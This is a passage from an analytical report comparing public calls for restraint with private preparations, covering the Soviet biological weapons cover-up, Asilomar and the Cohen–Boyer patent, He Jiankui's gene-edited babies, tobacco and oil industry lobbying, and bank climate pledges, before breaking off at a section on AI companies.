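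Internal papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show how the Kremlin reacted. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry circulated a draft that proposed telling Western governments that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and exchanging some information. Five days later the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict every previous denial. The next day a deputy foreign minister withdrew what he called "unfortunate ambiguous wording". The earlier denials had become a reason to continue the cover-up, because each one made the truth harder to admit.

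In May the British and American ambassadors formally protested. Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, then wrote to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, with a very selective account of the programme. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to the world and to one another, including their own president. It is unclear how much Gorbachev had known before this letter. On 1 August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious.

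The programme as a whole was deceptive, because the people running it knew about the ban and built a cover story to evade it. But Gorbachev's general support for arms limits may well have been sincere. He was calling for greater openness and trying to slow the nuclear arms race while officials beneath him misled him about biological weapons. By August 1990 Shevardnadze could no longer claim to have been misled, because he knew about the concealment and had taken part in discussions about it. In his memoirs he alluded to an unpleasant story about his honesty that he did not want to tell.

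Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, told President Bush in February 1992 that the accusations were true, and repeated this in the Russian press that spring. Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, said the head of the KGB had then ordered the military to scrap the production facilities, but the laboratories had simply moved to another region. Later that year Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected to the United States and supplied more detail.

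The admission came twenty years after the convention. In 1998 a senior general in the Russian defence ministry still denied that the facility had caused the outbreak, and suggested that someone might have staged it to discredit the institute. Leitenberg and Zilinskas report that Gorbachev tried to end the programme but that Britain and the United States never obtained clear evidence that he had succeeded.

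### What the archives leave out

These cases are well documented partly by luck. Hoffman's Kremlin memos come from the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party staff member, which ended up at Stanford University. Without them, historians would know far less about who in Moscow argued for the cover-up. In a paper for the National Defense University, Zilinskas explains that much of what historians know about the founding of Biopreparat comes from scientists who heard about it from military colleagues, sometimes in relaxed moments, and later talked to interviewers or wrote memoirs. The American experiments became public because a retired adviser published his diary.

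Archives are a poor guide to how common deception is. They over-represent cases in which somebody exposed a state for preparing weapons while supporting limits, and people have more reason to expose a scandal than a harmless precaution. If a government prepared for a treaty to fail and then abandoned the preparations when it succeeded, few defectors or writers would report it. Restraint is also difficult to document. The United States ended its offensive biological programme in 1969, but no defector could have proved that it had, and Soviet leaders believed the programme was continuing.

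The archives also miss any deception that has worked so far, so the true number of dual tracks could be higher or lower than the recorded number. The recorded delays before exposure are almost certainly biased towards shorter ones, because the average leaves out secrets that nobody has yet discovered. The first public account of the hydronuclear experiments took 16 years to appear, and Pasechnik exposed Biopreparat 17 years after the convention was signed. The typical delay is probably longer.

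Uneven access to records also affects which explanations look plausible. Historians can follow the quarrels between the AEC, the Pentagon and the State Department almost week by week, although American censors sometimes withhold passages that their predecessors had released. For the Soviet decision to resume testing in 1961, historians often have to rely on American analysts' guesses. This makes the Soviet government look more united than the American one. Katayev's papers show that ministries in Moscow quarrelled too, at least in 1990, and similar papers from 1961 might reveal officials who wanted to keep the moratorium.

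## Scientists who called for a halt and continued to prepare

Scientists who call for a halt often sign the call themselves and run the laboratory concerned, so their words and work are easier to compare than a government's. Two cases from biology had very different outcomes. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked for a halt to certain genetic experiments, and three months later Stanford University applied for a patent on a method that two of them had developed. In 2017 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, urged caution about gene editing while secretly recruiting couples for an experiment to create gene-edited babies.

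### What the 1974 letter covered

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. To copy a piece, they can insert it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria duplicate as they multiply. By 1974 biologists hoped that this technique, called gene cloning, would show how genes work and perhaps let bacteria manufacture drugs such as insulin. But the bacterium they usually used, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, and some feared that it would carry dangerous genes out of the laboratory.

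Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already stopped such work in his own laboratory. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how his student Janet Mertz planned in 1971 to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*. She dropped the plan after a virologist objected that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene, and Berg suspended the work that winter. He held back alone, which let Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hallway, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) get the credit for being first. In 1973 they cloned bacterial DNA and then, with another of Berg's students, John Morrow, frog DNA, which Morrow thought much less likely to raise safety concerns. Berg learned of the frog experiment only afterwards and was upset.

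On 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer, Cohen and seven colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first involved plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain lacked, and plasmids with combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics that did not exist in nature. The second involved joining DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

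The signers asked scientists to weigh carefully any plans to join other animal DNA to plasmids, as Morrow, Boyer and Cohen had done with frog DNA, but did not ask them to stop. They did not mention patents or commercial use. The halt was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signers wanted an international meeting early the next year to discuss both.

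According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the halt. The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines the following year. Berg (1995) wrote that the overwhelming opinion by then was that these experiments had posed no risk. That does not make the letter insincere, since its signers had admitted that they were concerned about potential rather than demonstrated risks.

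### Who pressed for the patent

Niels Reimers, who ran Stanford's technology licensing office, suggested a patent after reading about the cloning work in a newspaper in May 1974. In an oral history, *Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing and the Cohen/Boyer Cloning Patents* (1998), Reimers recalls that Cohen at first wanted no patents. Reimers told him that companies would not spend heavily on developing a drug without exclusive rights, and that Stanford could use licences to make them follow safety guidelines. Cohen gave in, and Boyer seems to have needed little persuading. Cohen signed a formal description of the invention on 24 June, about a month before the letter appeared.

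Stanford filed its patent application on 4 November 1974, during the halt. The date is weak evidence of Stanford's motives, because American law gave inventors one year after publication to file, and the first cloning paper had appeared in November 1973. Stanford had to file that month or lose its rights.

Several scientists objected to the patent application. An anonymous reviewer whom Stanford consulted expected the patent to earn considerable royalties, but called the application "somewhat ill-conceived" and said that it disregarded other scientists' contributions. Morrow and Robert Helling, who had each co-written one of the cloning papers, refused to sign statements that they were not co-inventors. Morrow also asked how anyone could patent work that the NIH had mainly paid for, and insisted that the patent should not restrict other scientists' research. Berg complained to Reimers that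 he and Mertz had done important earlier work.

These complaints were mostly about credit and public money. The one most relevant to a dual track appears in a letter that Reimers sent to a Stanford administrator on 10 February 1975, two weeks before Asilomar. He reported that the university's biochemists were concerned about how other scientists would see Stanford's motives if it sought a patent while advising them to "go slow". The group discussed abandoning the application or transferring it to an outside corporation, but Stanford went ahead. The patent office granted the first patent in 1980. Hughes (2001), in *Making Dollars out of DNA*, treats the patent as a turning point in the commercialisation of molecular biology.

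### How far this was a dual track

The letter calling for a halt came from a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, not from Stanford, although Reimers evidently expected people to associate its advice with the university. Cohen and Boyer were the most clearly on both sides, since they had signed the letter and stood to benefit from the patent.

The patent application gave both universities a financial interest in the wide use of gene cloning, including, eventually, the experiments that the letter deferred. It did not make a laboratory any readier to do those experiments, as cabinets or trained staff would have. According to Yi, Boyer was already considering how to produce human insulin in 1974, but that meant using human DNA, and the letter asked scientists to weigh such work carefully, not to defer it. Most of the preparation was therefore outside the halt, which makes this a rather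 weak example of scientists urging caution while preparing for riskier work.

The secrecy is a better reason for criticism. Berg worried that publicity about the patent would derail the safety discussions, and most scientists in the field did not know about it before or during Asilomar. When Helling asked Cohen about it there, Cohen refused to discuss it. Some participants had heard about the application, but many others were probably debating rules for a technique without knowing that Stanford had applied to patent it on behalf of two of its best-known developers. The signers could have mentioned the plan in their letter, since Cohen had submitted the invention a month earlier. Cohen initially gave up his personal royalties, which would have been a more convincing signal if he had not later decided to take them.

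Boyer founded Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976, more than a year after Asilomar, so he broke no promise. But Genentech benefited from the rules that followed. Competitors at Harvard and UCSF who wanted to clone natural human insulin DNA needed a laboratory of the strictest safety grade. Boyer instead arranged for chemists to build an artificial insulin gene, which the NIH guidelines did not cover, and by September 1978 Genentech and its partners had used it to make insulin in bacteria. Yi argues that without Asilomar a competitor might have made insulin first.

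This resembles a firm profiting from a rule that raises its rivals' costs. However, Boyer approached the chemists only in February 1977, and nothing suggests that he foresaw the advantage when he signed the letter. An artificial gene also avoided the danger that the guidelines addressed, that natural DNA might carry unknown and harmful fragments.

### The uncertified plasmid of 1977

The race to clone the insulin gene led to a breach of the rules. Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF, began cloning the rat insulin gene on 16 January 1977. He used the plasmid pBR322, from Boyer's laboratory. The NIH had approved it but not yet certified it for use, and Ullrich mistakenly thought approval was enough.

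The laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February. Its scientists went on working with the bacteria for some time and showed that one set contained insulin sequences. They eventually destroyed the clones. They wrote in their published paper that they had used a different plasmid, pMB9. But they had finished the experiment only three weeks after the NIH certified pMB9, and some people suspected that they had not done it as described. UCSF investigated after rumours spread, and reported to the NIH in January 1978.

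Using the plasmid may have been an honest mistake, but continuing after 4 February was not. An observer who was in Boyer's laboratory during this period wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Even so, the episode is better described as breaking a rule than as urging caution while preparing for riskier work, because neither Goodman nor Ullrich had signed the 1974 letter.

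It does count against Stanford's claim that a patent would make the research safer. Cohen had told a symposium in June 1976 that Stanford would require industrial licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. But Stanford had no patent to license in 1977, and a licensing condition for companies would not have applied to a university laboratory.

### He Jiankui's public caution and private project

CRISPR is a tool for changing DNA at chosen points. Changes to an adult patient's cells normally end with that patient, but changes to an embryo can pass to later generations. The organisers of an international summit in 2015 said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start pregnancies until scientists had resolved the safety questions.

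He Jiankui took the same position in a 2017 speech, which China Daily later quoted. He urged "a very careful view" of gene editing because any failure might doom the whole field. By then he had probably already started the project. Newser's *Scientist behind gene-edited babies kept work shrouded in secrecy* reports that he told the Associated Press in October 2018 that he had been working on it for more than two years.

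On 10 June 2017, He Jiankui met two couples at his university in Shenzhen to discuss taking part in his embryo-editing experiment, according to Jon Cohen's *The Untold Story of the 'Circle of Trust'* (2019). Seven weeks later he gave a talk in the United States on the safety of editing human, monkey and mouse embryos. In February 2018 he told Matthew Porteus, a geneticist at Stanford, that he intended to try human gene editing. *Worries, questions grow on claim of gene-edited babies* reports Porteus's account that he called this irresponsible and said it could put the entire field at risk. Twin girls were born from the experiment that October. In November he published ethical principles for embryo editing, which the journal later retracted.

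The most charitable explanation is that He Jiankui came to believe he had met his own condition. 叶 and 邸 (2018) report in *贺建奎终于出场* that he told the second summit, in Hong Kong on 28 November 2018, that experiments on animals and human embryos had verified the method's safety. He also claimed to have followed guidelines that the American national academies issued in 2017. Begley (2019), in *For Rules on Creating 'CRISPR babies' from Edited Embryos*, summarises those guidelines as advice to proceed with extreme caution if society agrees. Society had not agreed, and could hardly have done so while the project was secret.

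A sincere change of mind would not explain the concealment either. He Jiankui has said he kept information from some of the medical staff, and *How a Chinese Scientist Broke the Rules* (Rana, 2019) reports that he faked a test. According to *2020 再看基因編輯嬰兒* (區, 2020), the provincial government's investigators concluded that he had raised his own funds and deliberately evaded supervision for personal fame and gain. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

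He was deceptive in a way that Boyer and Cohen were not, because he did what he had said nobody should yet do. Boyer and Cohen deferred the experiments they had asked others to defer. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and chaired the Hong Kong summit, told the meeting that the trial's lack of transparency had broken the scientific community's rules.

### Who knew about the babies

According to Rana, almost nobody at the hospital where the twins were born knew that they were gene-edited. It is harder to say what the university's administrators knew. The first meeting with couples took place on university premises, but the administrators may not have known what it was for. The official inquiry mainly blamed He Jiankui, which may be right, but the government had a reputation to protect. According to *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*,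 He Jiankui's financial ties to companies and his support from political and scientific institutions remain unclear.

Far more people outside the project knew or suspected. Jon Cohen reports that a public relations specialist hired by He Jiankui listed about sixty of them. According to RNZ (2019), they included leading scientists in China and the United States, business executives, a fertility specialist and at least one Chinese politician. Some knew much less than others. William Hurlbut, a Stanford ethicist who had talked with He Jiankui for many hours over two years, says he strongly suspected a pregnancy but did not know of one.

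Some of these scholars later defended their silence by saying they had been unsure what he intended, Kofler notes in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (2019). This may be true of people who had heard only general talk about embryo editing, but it is less convincing for anyone he had told of a definite plan. A year after the announcement, American researchers and universities had still given incomplete or equivocal accounts of their involvement, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019).

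### What outsiders could have checked

Other scientists learned of the patent partly because Stanford's lawyer needed signatures from Morrow and Helling, who then asked questions. A careful reader in August 1974 could have learned a good deal from published sources. The letter stated which experiments it covered, the signers' papers showed that Boyer and Cohen led the field, and the *New York Times* had reported in May that bacteria might one day make insulin. But Cohen's description of the invention was an internal Stanford document, and the university did not apply for the patent until November.

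He Jiankui's project came to light largely because he wanted recognition for it. He had submitted a paper and spoken to the AP, but had not told the summit's organisers about any clinical results, according to GEN's *CRISPR's China Crisis*. A few days before the summit, the paper reached an outside expert, Kiran Musunuru, who told science writers that he was "horrified", according to CASW's *Science or science fiction?* Before then, the public could have learned that He Jiankui edited human embryos in the laboratory, lectured on their safety and had two genetics companies, but not that he had recruited couples. China ordered his team to stop on 29 November, after the babies had been born.

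Both cases are imperfect guides to large organisations. He Jiankui both made the public statements and ran the experiment, so a misunderstanding between departments cannot explain the gap between what he said and what he did. In a company, one person may write the warning and another approve the budget. Stanford in 1974 is a closer comparison, because Berg, Cohen and Reimers wanted different things and the university's conduct resulted from all three.

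Scientists also have a reason to reveal their secret work. They usually have to publish to get credit for a discovery, which limits how long they can keep it secret. A company may not have this reason, because it can profit from a technology that it uses only internally. It will probably have more employees who could expose the work, but they might not do so. About sixty outsiders knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing, and none of them stopped him.

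## Tobacco, oil and banks: private papers and spending against public statements

He Jiankui exposed his own project because he wanted credit for it. Companies seldom want credit for what they plan in private, so outsiders usually learn of those plans only when a court or legislature demands a company's papers or an employee leaks them. Without such papers, outsiders can compare what a company says with how it spends its money.

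### Tobacco companies' campaigns against youth smoking

Tobacco companies are best known for denying that smoking was dangerous, but from the 1980s American companies also paid for programmes that discouraged children from smoking, which was a kind of call for restraint. *Tobacco Industry Youth Smoking Prevention Programs* (Landman, Ling and Glantz, 2002) used the industry's own documents to find out what the companies wanted from these programmes.

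UCSF's *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002) summarises a study of nearly 500 documents that lawsuits made public in the 1990s. The researchers, two of whom worked at UCSF, concluded that tobacco companies started youth anti-smoking programmes to head off laws restricting their business. In the mid-1980s the Tobacco Institute, a trade association, asked its lobbyists to rate the programmes as a legislative tool. Philip Morris wrote in 1991 that it would judge its "youth initiatives" by whether legislators proposed and passed fewer limits on its sales and marketing, and more laws that favoured the industry.

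These papers do not rule out that the companies also wanted to protect children, since a lobbyist's memo would naturally focus on pleasing legislators even if a programme had both aims. But the researchers found no sign that any company had studied whether its programme reduced smoking, as a company that wanted fewer children to smoke presumably would have. The companies did collect information from the children who took part, including their social habits and attitudes to smoking, and it was very similar to what a marketing department would need to sell them cigarettes.

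Lawsuits produce a biased selection of documents. In Minnesota's case against the tobacco industry, the companies released about 27 million pages, from which the state's lawyers picked about 380,000 as key to the trial. Lawyers suing a company look for evidence against it, so they had little reason to pick a memo by an employee who sincerely wanted to keep children from smoking. This selection can make a cynical motive look more common than it was, but it cannot account for the 1991 document, in which Philip Morris set out its own measure of success.

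In a longer conference summary, Landman and colleagues add that the industry aimed the programmes at parents, shopkeepers and legislators too, and used them to fight taxes, marketing restrictions and clean indoor air laws around the world. This closely fits Brunsson's idea that talk can make the opposite action easier. The companies told children that smoking was a choice for adults, so selling cigarettes to adults did not contradict the message. Fighting marketing restrictions came closer to contradicting it, because children see advertisements too.

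In the late 1990s, Philip Morris created a youth smoking prevention department and gave it $100 million a year, according to *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, a study of the company's work on helping smokers quit. A former senior vice president for marketing and sales ran the department. Even at that cost, the department is weak evidence of sincerity, for the same reason as Tarn's safety audit, because an insincere company would pay just as much to avoid a more expensive law. At the time, Philip Morris faced numerous state lawsuits and a federal bill that would have raised tobacco taxes, restricted advertising and fined companies if youth smoking did not fall far enough. The possible fines gave the company a financial reason to want fewer young smokers, whatever its executives felt about them.

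The few studies of the industry's programmes concluded that they did not prevent youth smoking and might even encourage it, as UCSF reports.

Tobacco companies also supported limits on themselves because the limits were weak. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a review of the lessons from tobacco, describes a 1989 planning document written for a large British-based company. The document showed that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing did not work, but promoted them to keep governments from passing binding laws and to gain access to officials. The companies benefited without raising their rivals' costs, because the ineffective agreements took the place of laws that would have reduced their sales.

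### Philip Morris International and the tobacco treaty

Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro and other brands outside the United States, became a separate company in 2008. It has since claimed to be committed to a "smoke-free future", in which smokers switch to products that deliver nicotine without burning tobacco. In July 2017 Reuters published an investigation based on thousands of pages of the company's internal papers from 2009 to 2016. Arab News also published the investigation, as *Inside Philip Morris’ campaign to subvert the global anti-smoking treaty* (2017).

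The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control is a treaty that countries adopted in 2003. It has led dozens of them to raise tobacco taxes, ban smoking in public places and enlarge the warnings on cigarette packs. In a 2014 presentation, Philip Morris International said it had supported the treaty's enactment, but called it a "regulatory runaway train" driven by "anti-tobacco extremists". The company also advised in the presentation that "roadblocks are as important as solutions".

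The treaty's members meet every two years. For the 2014 meeting in Moscow, the company set up a coordinating room with space for 42 people. One proposal would have excluded tobacco from trade agreements, which the company had used to challenge anti-smoking laws. Delegates weakened it until it no longer mentioned the exclusion. On the last day Chris Koddermann, the executive in charge, emailed 33 colleagues to congratulate them on "a tremendous outcome". Two years later, in New Delhi, the company's executives worked from a hotel an hour from the meeting and met Vietnamese delegates without telling the organisers.

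The company said none of this was improper. Tony Snyder, its vice president of communications, said speaking with governments was part of its everyday business. Andrew Cave, a director of corporate affairs, confirmed the meetings with the Vietnamese delegates and said they had complied with Vietnamese law and the company's own procedures. He told Reuters to focus on the industry's work on less harmful products. Cave had earlier told Reuters that the company ran no formal campaign aimed at the treaty's meetings, but the coordinating room appears to have been for such a campaign.

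The papers are better evidence of what the company wanted than of what it achieved. They do not show how it got the outcome it wanted in Moscow, and a Thai delegate who chaired many of the discussions said that delegates had genuinely disagreed and that lobbying would not have decided the result. Reuters counted more than six health officials for every finance-related delegate at the first meeting in 2006 and just over three in 2016. The company had wanted this shift, but governments may have had their own reasons for it, since the treaty had moved on to tax and trade. In Uganda the company sent an executive to argue against a new tobacco law, but the president signed it.

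Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Reuters Exposes Massive Philip Morris Scheme to Fight Global Tobacco Control Efforts* (2017) called the smoke-free commitment a sham. The papers give that charge some support, but a company might sincerely want to replace cigarettes over several decades while protecting the cigarette profits that pay for the change. Philip Morris's opposition to a recommended minimum tax of 70% is harder to reconcile with the commitment, because high cigarette taxes would push smokers towards the newer products if governments taxed those less.

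*Inside the strategy doc Philip Morris never meant you to see* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2024) describes a leaked plan by Philip Morris's Japanese branch to seek favourable tax treatment for Iqos, a device that heats tobacco without burning it, and exemptions from limits on indoor smoking. The company would have reason to seek these whether it wanted smokers to switch or merely wanted to sell more Iqos. Ending cigarette promotion in places where Iqos already sold well would be stronger evidence that it wanted smokers to switch, because only a company with that aim would be likely to accept the lost sales.

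### The oil papers that Congress obtained

On 30 April 2024, Democratic staff on two congressional committees published *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak*. The Medical Society Consortium on Climate and Health, in a piece of the same title, says the staff had spent nearly three years investigating ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, BP and two business associations. The report drew on more than 4,500 previously undisclosed documents, all of which the committees had obtained by subpoena, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Holding Big Oil Accountable for Climate Costs*.

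The documents date back to November 2015 (Helen Li, 2024, *Congressional report reveals how big oil engaged in disinformation*), the month before governments adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change. By then the large oil companies had mostly stopped denying climate change. The staff's main accusation is that the companies then lobbied against climate rules they supported in public. The Senate Budget Committee's summary of the evidence, *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak*, lists the Paris Agreement and limits on methane among the policies the companies only claimed to support. It also says they misled the public about how safe natural gas was for the climate and how committed they were to fuel made from algae.

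According to *Unveiling Big Oil's Campaign of Lies*, by the American environmental group NRDC, BP wrote internally that "no one is committed to anything other than to stay in the game". NRDC takes "the game" to mean producing fossil fuels. This may be right, but the line alone does not establish what the game was or who "no one" referred to. Readers would need the rest of the message to know whether its writer was describing BP's policy or complaining about it.

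The selection problem is worse with the congressional report than with the tobacco archives. Anyone can search the archives for documents that earlier researchers ignored. For the congressional report, the staff of one party chose which of the 4,500 documents to quote, and they had no duty to present the companies' side.

The two American companies publicly defended their production well before the report. ExxonMobil argued in 2020 that if one company cut production, another would simply produce more, and Chevron made a similar argument in 2019. *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell* (Li, Trencher and Asuka, 2022) includes both statements. Like Tarn's argument for not halting alone, this argument is consistent with asking for a limit that binds everyone, such as a carbon tax. It does not excuse lobbying against that limit, and the study cites reports that all four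 companies did so while stating support for carbon pricing. If the reports are right, the lobbying is much stronger evidence of bad faith than the production.

### Comparing words, strategies and money

Li and colleagues compared the four companies' public documents and accounts from 2009 to 2020 in three steps. The method requires no subpoena and would work for any organisation that publishes enough about itself, including AI companies.

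They first counted how often 39 terms, such as "renewable", "net zero" and "methane", appeared in each annual report, then divided by the total number of words so that long reports would not score higher just because of their length. They treat the result as a rough measure of how much attention a company pays to the subject, but it does not distinguish support from opposition. ExxonMobil's statement that the Paris Agreement does not require individual companies to cut production would raise its score, because "Paris" is one of the terms.

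Next, they scored each company every year on 25 indicators. Fourteen were pledges or disclosures, such as promising to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, and the other eleven were actions. They gave a company 1 for meeting an indicator that year, −1 for doing or saying something that contradicted it, and 0 if they found no evidence either way.

The list of actions favours the companies, because five of the eleven are concrete written plans, one is joining an industry climate group, and another is publishing figures on clean energy investment. Only four concern a company's operations or investments: producing less, exploring less, spending at least 1% of its investment budget on clean energy, and including a carbon price in its investment decisions. Even so, all four companies scored considerably lower for actions than for pledges in most years, and Chevron and ExxonMobil never scored above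 zero for actions.

Finally, the researchers examined the companies' finances and production. If a company was moving away from oil and gas, it should spend a smaller share of its capital budget (money for lasting assets such as wells and wind farms) on producing them and earn a smaller share of its income from them. It should also produce less oil and gas, hold smaller reserves and spend more on clean energy. The researchers mostly used shares and changes since 2009 because the price of oil makes the totals vary from year to year.

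| | Words in annual reports | Clean energy as a share of capital spending, 2010 to September 2018 | Oil and gas production, 2009 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Climate change terms rose from 22 to 326 | Over 2% | Rose |
| Shell | "Low-carbon energy" rose from 59 to 503 | 1.33% | Rose |
| Chevron | "Climate" appeared 45 times in twelve years | About 0.2% | Rose |
| ExxonMobil | Unclear, because most reports were short summaries | About 0.2% | Fell |

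BP had more renewable generating capacity than the other three, but its 2,000 megawatts equalled the capacity of about two large gas-fired power stations. Shell had promised to invest $1 billion to $2 billion a year in renewables from 2018 to 2020, but it published a figure only for 2020, when it invested $0.9 billion. Li and colleagues conclude that none of the companies was becoming a clean energy business and that accusations of greenwashing appear well founded.

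The first conclusion is well supported. The second depends on timing, because the clean energy spending in the table ends in September 2018, before BP (in 2019) and Shell (in 2020) announced that they aimed for net-zero emissions. The figures show how little the companies were spending on clean energy before they made their largest promises, but not whether they kept those promises.

Oil and gas production accounted for 50% of BP's capital spending in 2018 and 67% in 2020, even as the company was promising to change. The share rose partly because BP was finishing old projects. It had planned 35 large ones since 2016, and 24 had started up. Oil projects take years to build, so much of BP's spending in 2020 must have followed from decisions made before its pledge. A share can also rise because a company cuts its other spending faster, as it might in a pandemic.

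New decisions are better evidence than total spending. In 2019, the year of its net-zero announcement, BP gained access to another 58,000 square kilometres for exploration. Shell said it would stop exploring in new areas after 2025, then added more than 38,000 square kilometres of undeveloped land and seabed to its holdings in 2020. Li and colleagues suspect that the 2025 deadline encouraged Shell to hurry. Neither Shell nor the nuclear powers that tested before their 1958 talks broke a promise by hurrying, but a promise to stop later can increase the activity in the meantime.

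ExxonMobil shows why spending and production are weak evidence of intent. It made far fewer climate pledges than BP or Shell, and openly rejected the idea that it should produce less. Yet it was the only one of the four whose production declined steadily, from about 4.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 3.8 million in 2020 (counting gas as its equivalent in oil). The researchers attributed the decline to the market. Someone who looked only at production might have thought ExxonMobil was the company with a climate policy. It also fits the dual-track pattern less well than BP, because its words and plans mostly agreed.

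In 2020, BP said it would gradually reduce its oil and gas production, and Li and colleagues gave it credit for being the only one of the four with a step-by-step strategy. But by 2024 it had announced that production would increase through 2027, according to NRDC. BP may have intended the cuts in 2020 and changed its mind when they looked less profitable. It announced the increase publicly, so nobody had to infer the change from its accounts, but by then investors and customers had already given it credit for the original pledge.

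### Banks that promised to lend differently

Oil companies borrow from banks, and many banks have also made climate promises. At the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, hundreds of banks, insurers and asset managers pledged $130 trillion towards reducing emissions and financing cleaner energy, according to The Japan Times (2024). MIT Sloan reports that banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance promised to align their lending and investment with net-zero emissions by 2050 and to set interim targets.

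Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, tested whether such promises changed what European banks did. They used credit registries, which are official databases of bank loans, so they did not have to rely on the banks' own accounts of their lending. Unlike Li and colleagues, they also compared banks that had made promises with banks that had not.

In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 19 countries, Sastry and colleagues found that banks reduced credit to the sectors they had made a high priority for cutting emissions. But banks with climate commitments did not change their lending or loan prices any differently from other banks. To take invented figures, suppose a bank with a pledge cuts its coal loans from €100 million to €80 million, while a bank without one cuts its coal loans from €50 million to €40 million. The first bank seems to be keeping its word,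 but both have cut by a fifth, so the pledge explains none of the reduction. Coal companies may have wanted to borrow less.

The April 2024 version found no evidence that banks with pledges had reduced the supply of credit to the sectors they targeted or increased their financing of renewable energy projects. A bank could also keep its promise by persuading borrowers to pollute less, but the borrowers of banks with pledges were no more likely than others to set targets for cutting emissions or to reduce their verified emissions.

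Sastry and colleagues report that their estimates rule out even moderate effects, so the study was probably not too small to detect an effect. The pledges might still have had a small effect, or one that will appear only as 2050 approaches.

Making a commitment still raised a bank's ESG rating, a score for environmental, social and governance performance that many investors use, according to the European Central Bank's edition of the paper. Share prices similarly rose after companies announced buybacks. The largest banks and those that already lent the most to polluting industries were the most likely to commit. They had the most to change and the most criticism to deflect, so their willingness to sign is equally consistent with sincere and cynical motives.

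Verner told MIT Sloan that there had been "more talk than action". The economist Omar Rachedi went further in a conference discussion of the paper, *Business as Usual* (2025), saying the result roughly amounted to greenwashing. Verner's description is safer because loan data don't show why banks lent as they did. The executives who signed a pledge may have meant it while the staff who approve loans carried on as before, which would be decoupling. Or a bank may have concluded that a client it turned away would borrow from a competitor.

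Sustainable Investor's *Banking on Climate Action* reports that the alliance later voted to relax its rules for members, arguing that a wider range of routes to net zero was compatible with the Paris Agreement. Weakening a pledge narrows the gap between the pledge and a bank's lending even if the lending doesn't improve, so a researcher who measured only the gap could mistake this for progress. Comparing the lending with the original pledge would avoid this mistake.

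### Automated searches for cheap talk

Li and colleagues had to read and score the documents themselves, which is practical for four companies but not for a thousand. Julia Bingler and colleagues instead used software built on *ClimateBert* (2021), a language model trained on more than two million paragraphs about climate change. Researchers can train such a model further, on examples that people have labelled, until it can sort new paragraphs by whether they contain a commitment and whether they are specific. "We are committed to a sustainable future" is a vague commitment, while "we will cut our refineries' emissions by 20% by 2030" is a specific one.

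In 2023 Bingler and colleagues applied this approach to companies in the MSCI World index, which covers large firms in developed countries. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) reports their finding that companies that disclosed climate information voluntarily often produced more cheap talk, while companies produced less when investors pressed them specifically about climate. More cheap talk also went with more negative news coverage and faster growth in emissions. The link with emissions matters most because it suggests that the software was detecting something about the companies' conduct as well as their prose.

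An earlier study by the same group concluded that companies' public support for a set of international guidelines on disclosing climate risks was mostly cheap talk, and that these companies chose to report mainly risks of little financial importance, according to *Fine-tuning ClimateBert transformer with ClimaText* (2023). The group's later work linked ownership by large institutional investors with less cheap talk. Westphal and Zajac's simplest model of buybacks showed the opposite pattern. Perhaps institutions have become more attentive since the 1980s, or perhaps they read reports more carefully than they check whether a company has done what it said.

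Any such software makes mistakes, which affect the comparison between companies. Suppose a program correctly labels 90% of vague commitments and 90% of specific ones. If 20% of a company's commitments are vague, the program will report 26%, made up of 18% that are vague and 8% that are specific but mislabelled. If another company's true figure is 60%, the program will report 58%, so the real difference of 40 percentage points shrinks to 32. Random errors like these make companies look more alike than they are, which would tend to hide a link with emissions rather than create one. Errors that depend on the industry are more dangerous because they could create a false link. For example, if the program often mislabelled oil companies' technical language as vague, it could produce a link with emissions that had nothing to do with sincerity.

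The software checks for vagueness, but in game theory even a precise promise is cheap talk if there is no penalty for breaking it. Shell's promise on renewables included an amount and a period, so a classifier would probably have counted it as specific. Li and colleagues could see that Shell had fallen short in 2020 because the promise was precise, but that precision did not create a penalty for falling short.

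## AI companies from 2015 to early 2026: warnings, plans and withdrawn promises

Several founders of AI companies warned about the technology before they began building it. Lawsuits, leaks and requests for public records have since exposed some of what they were planning at the time. These documents are less complete than the Cold War archives, and rivals released many of them to damage each other.

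### Altman's warning and his laboratory

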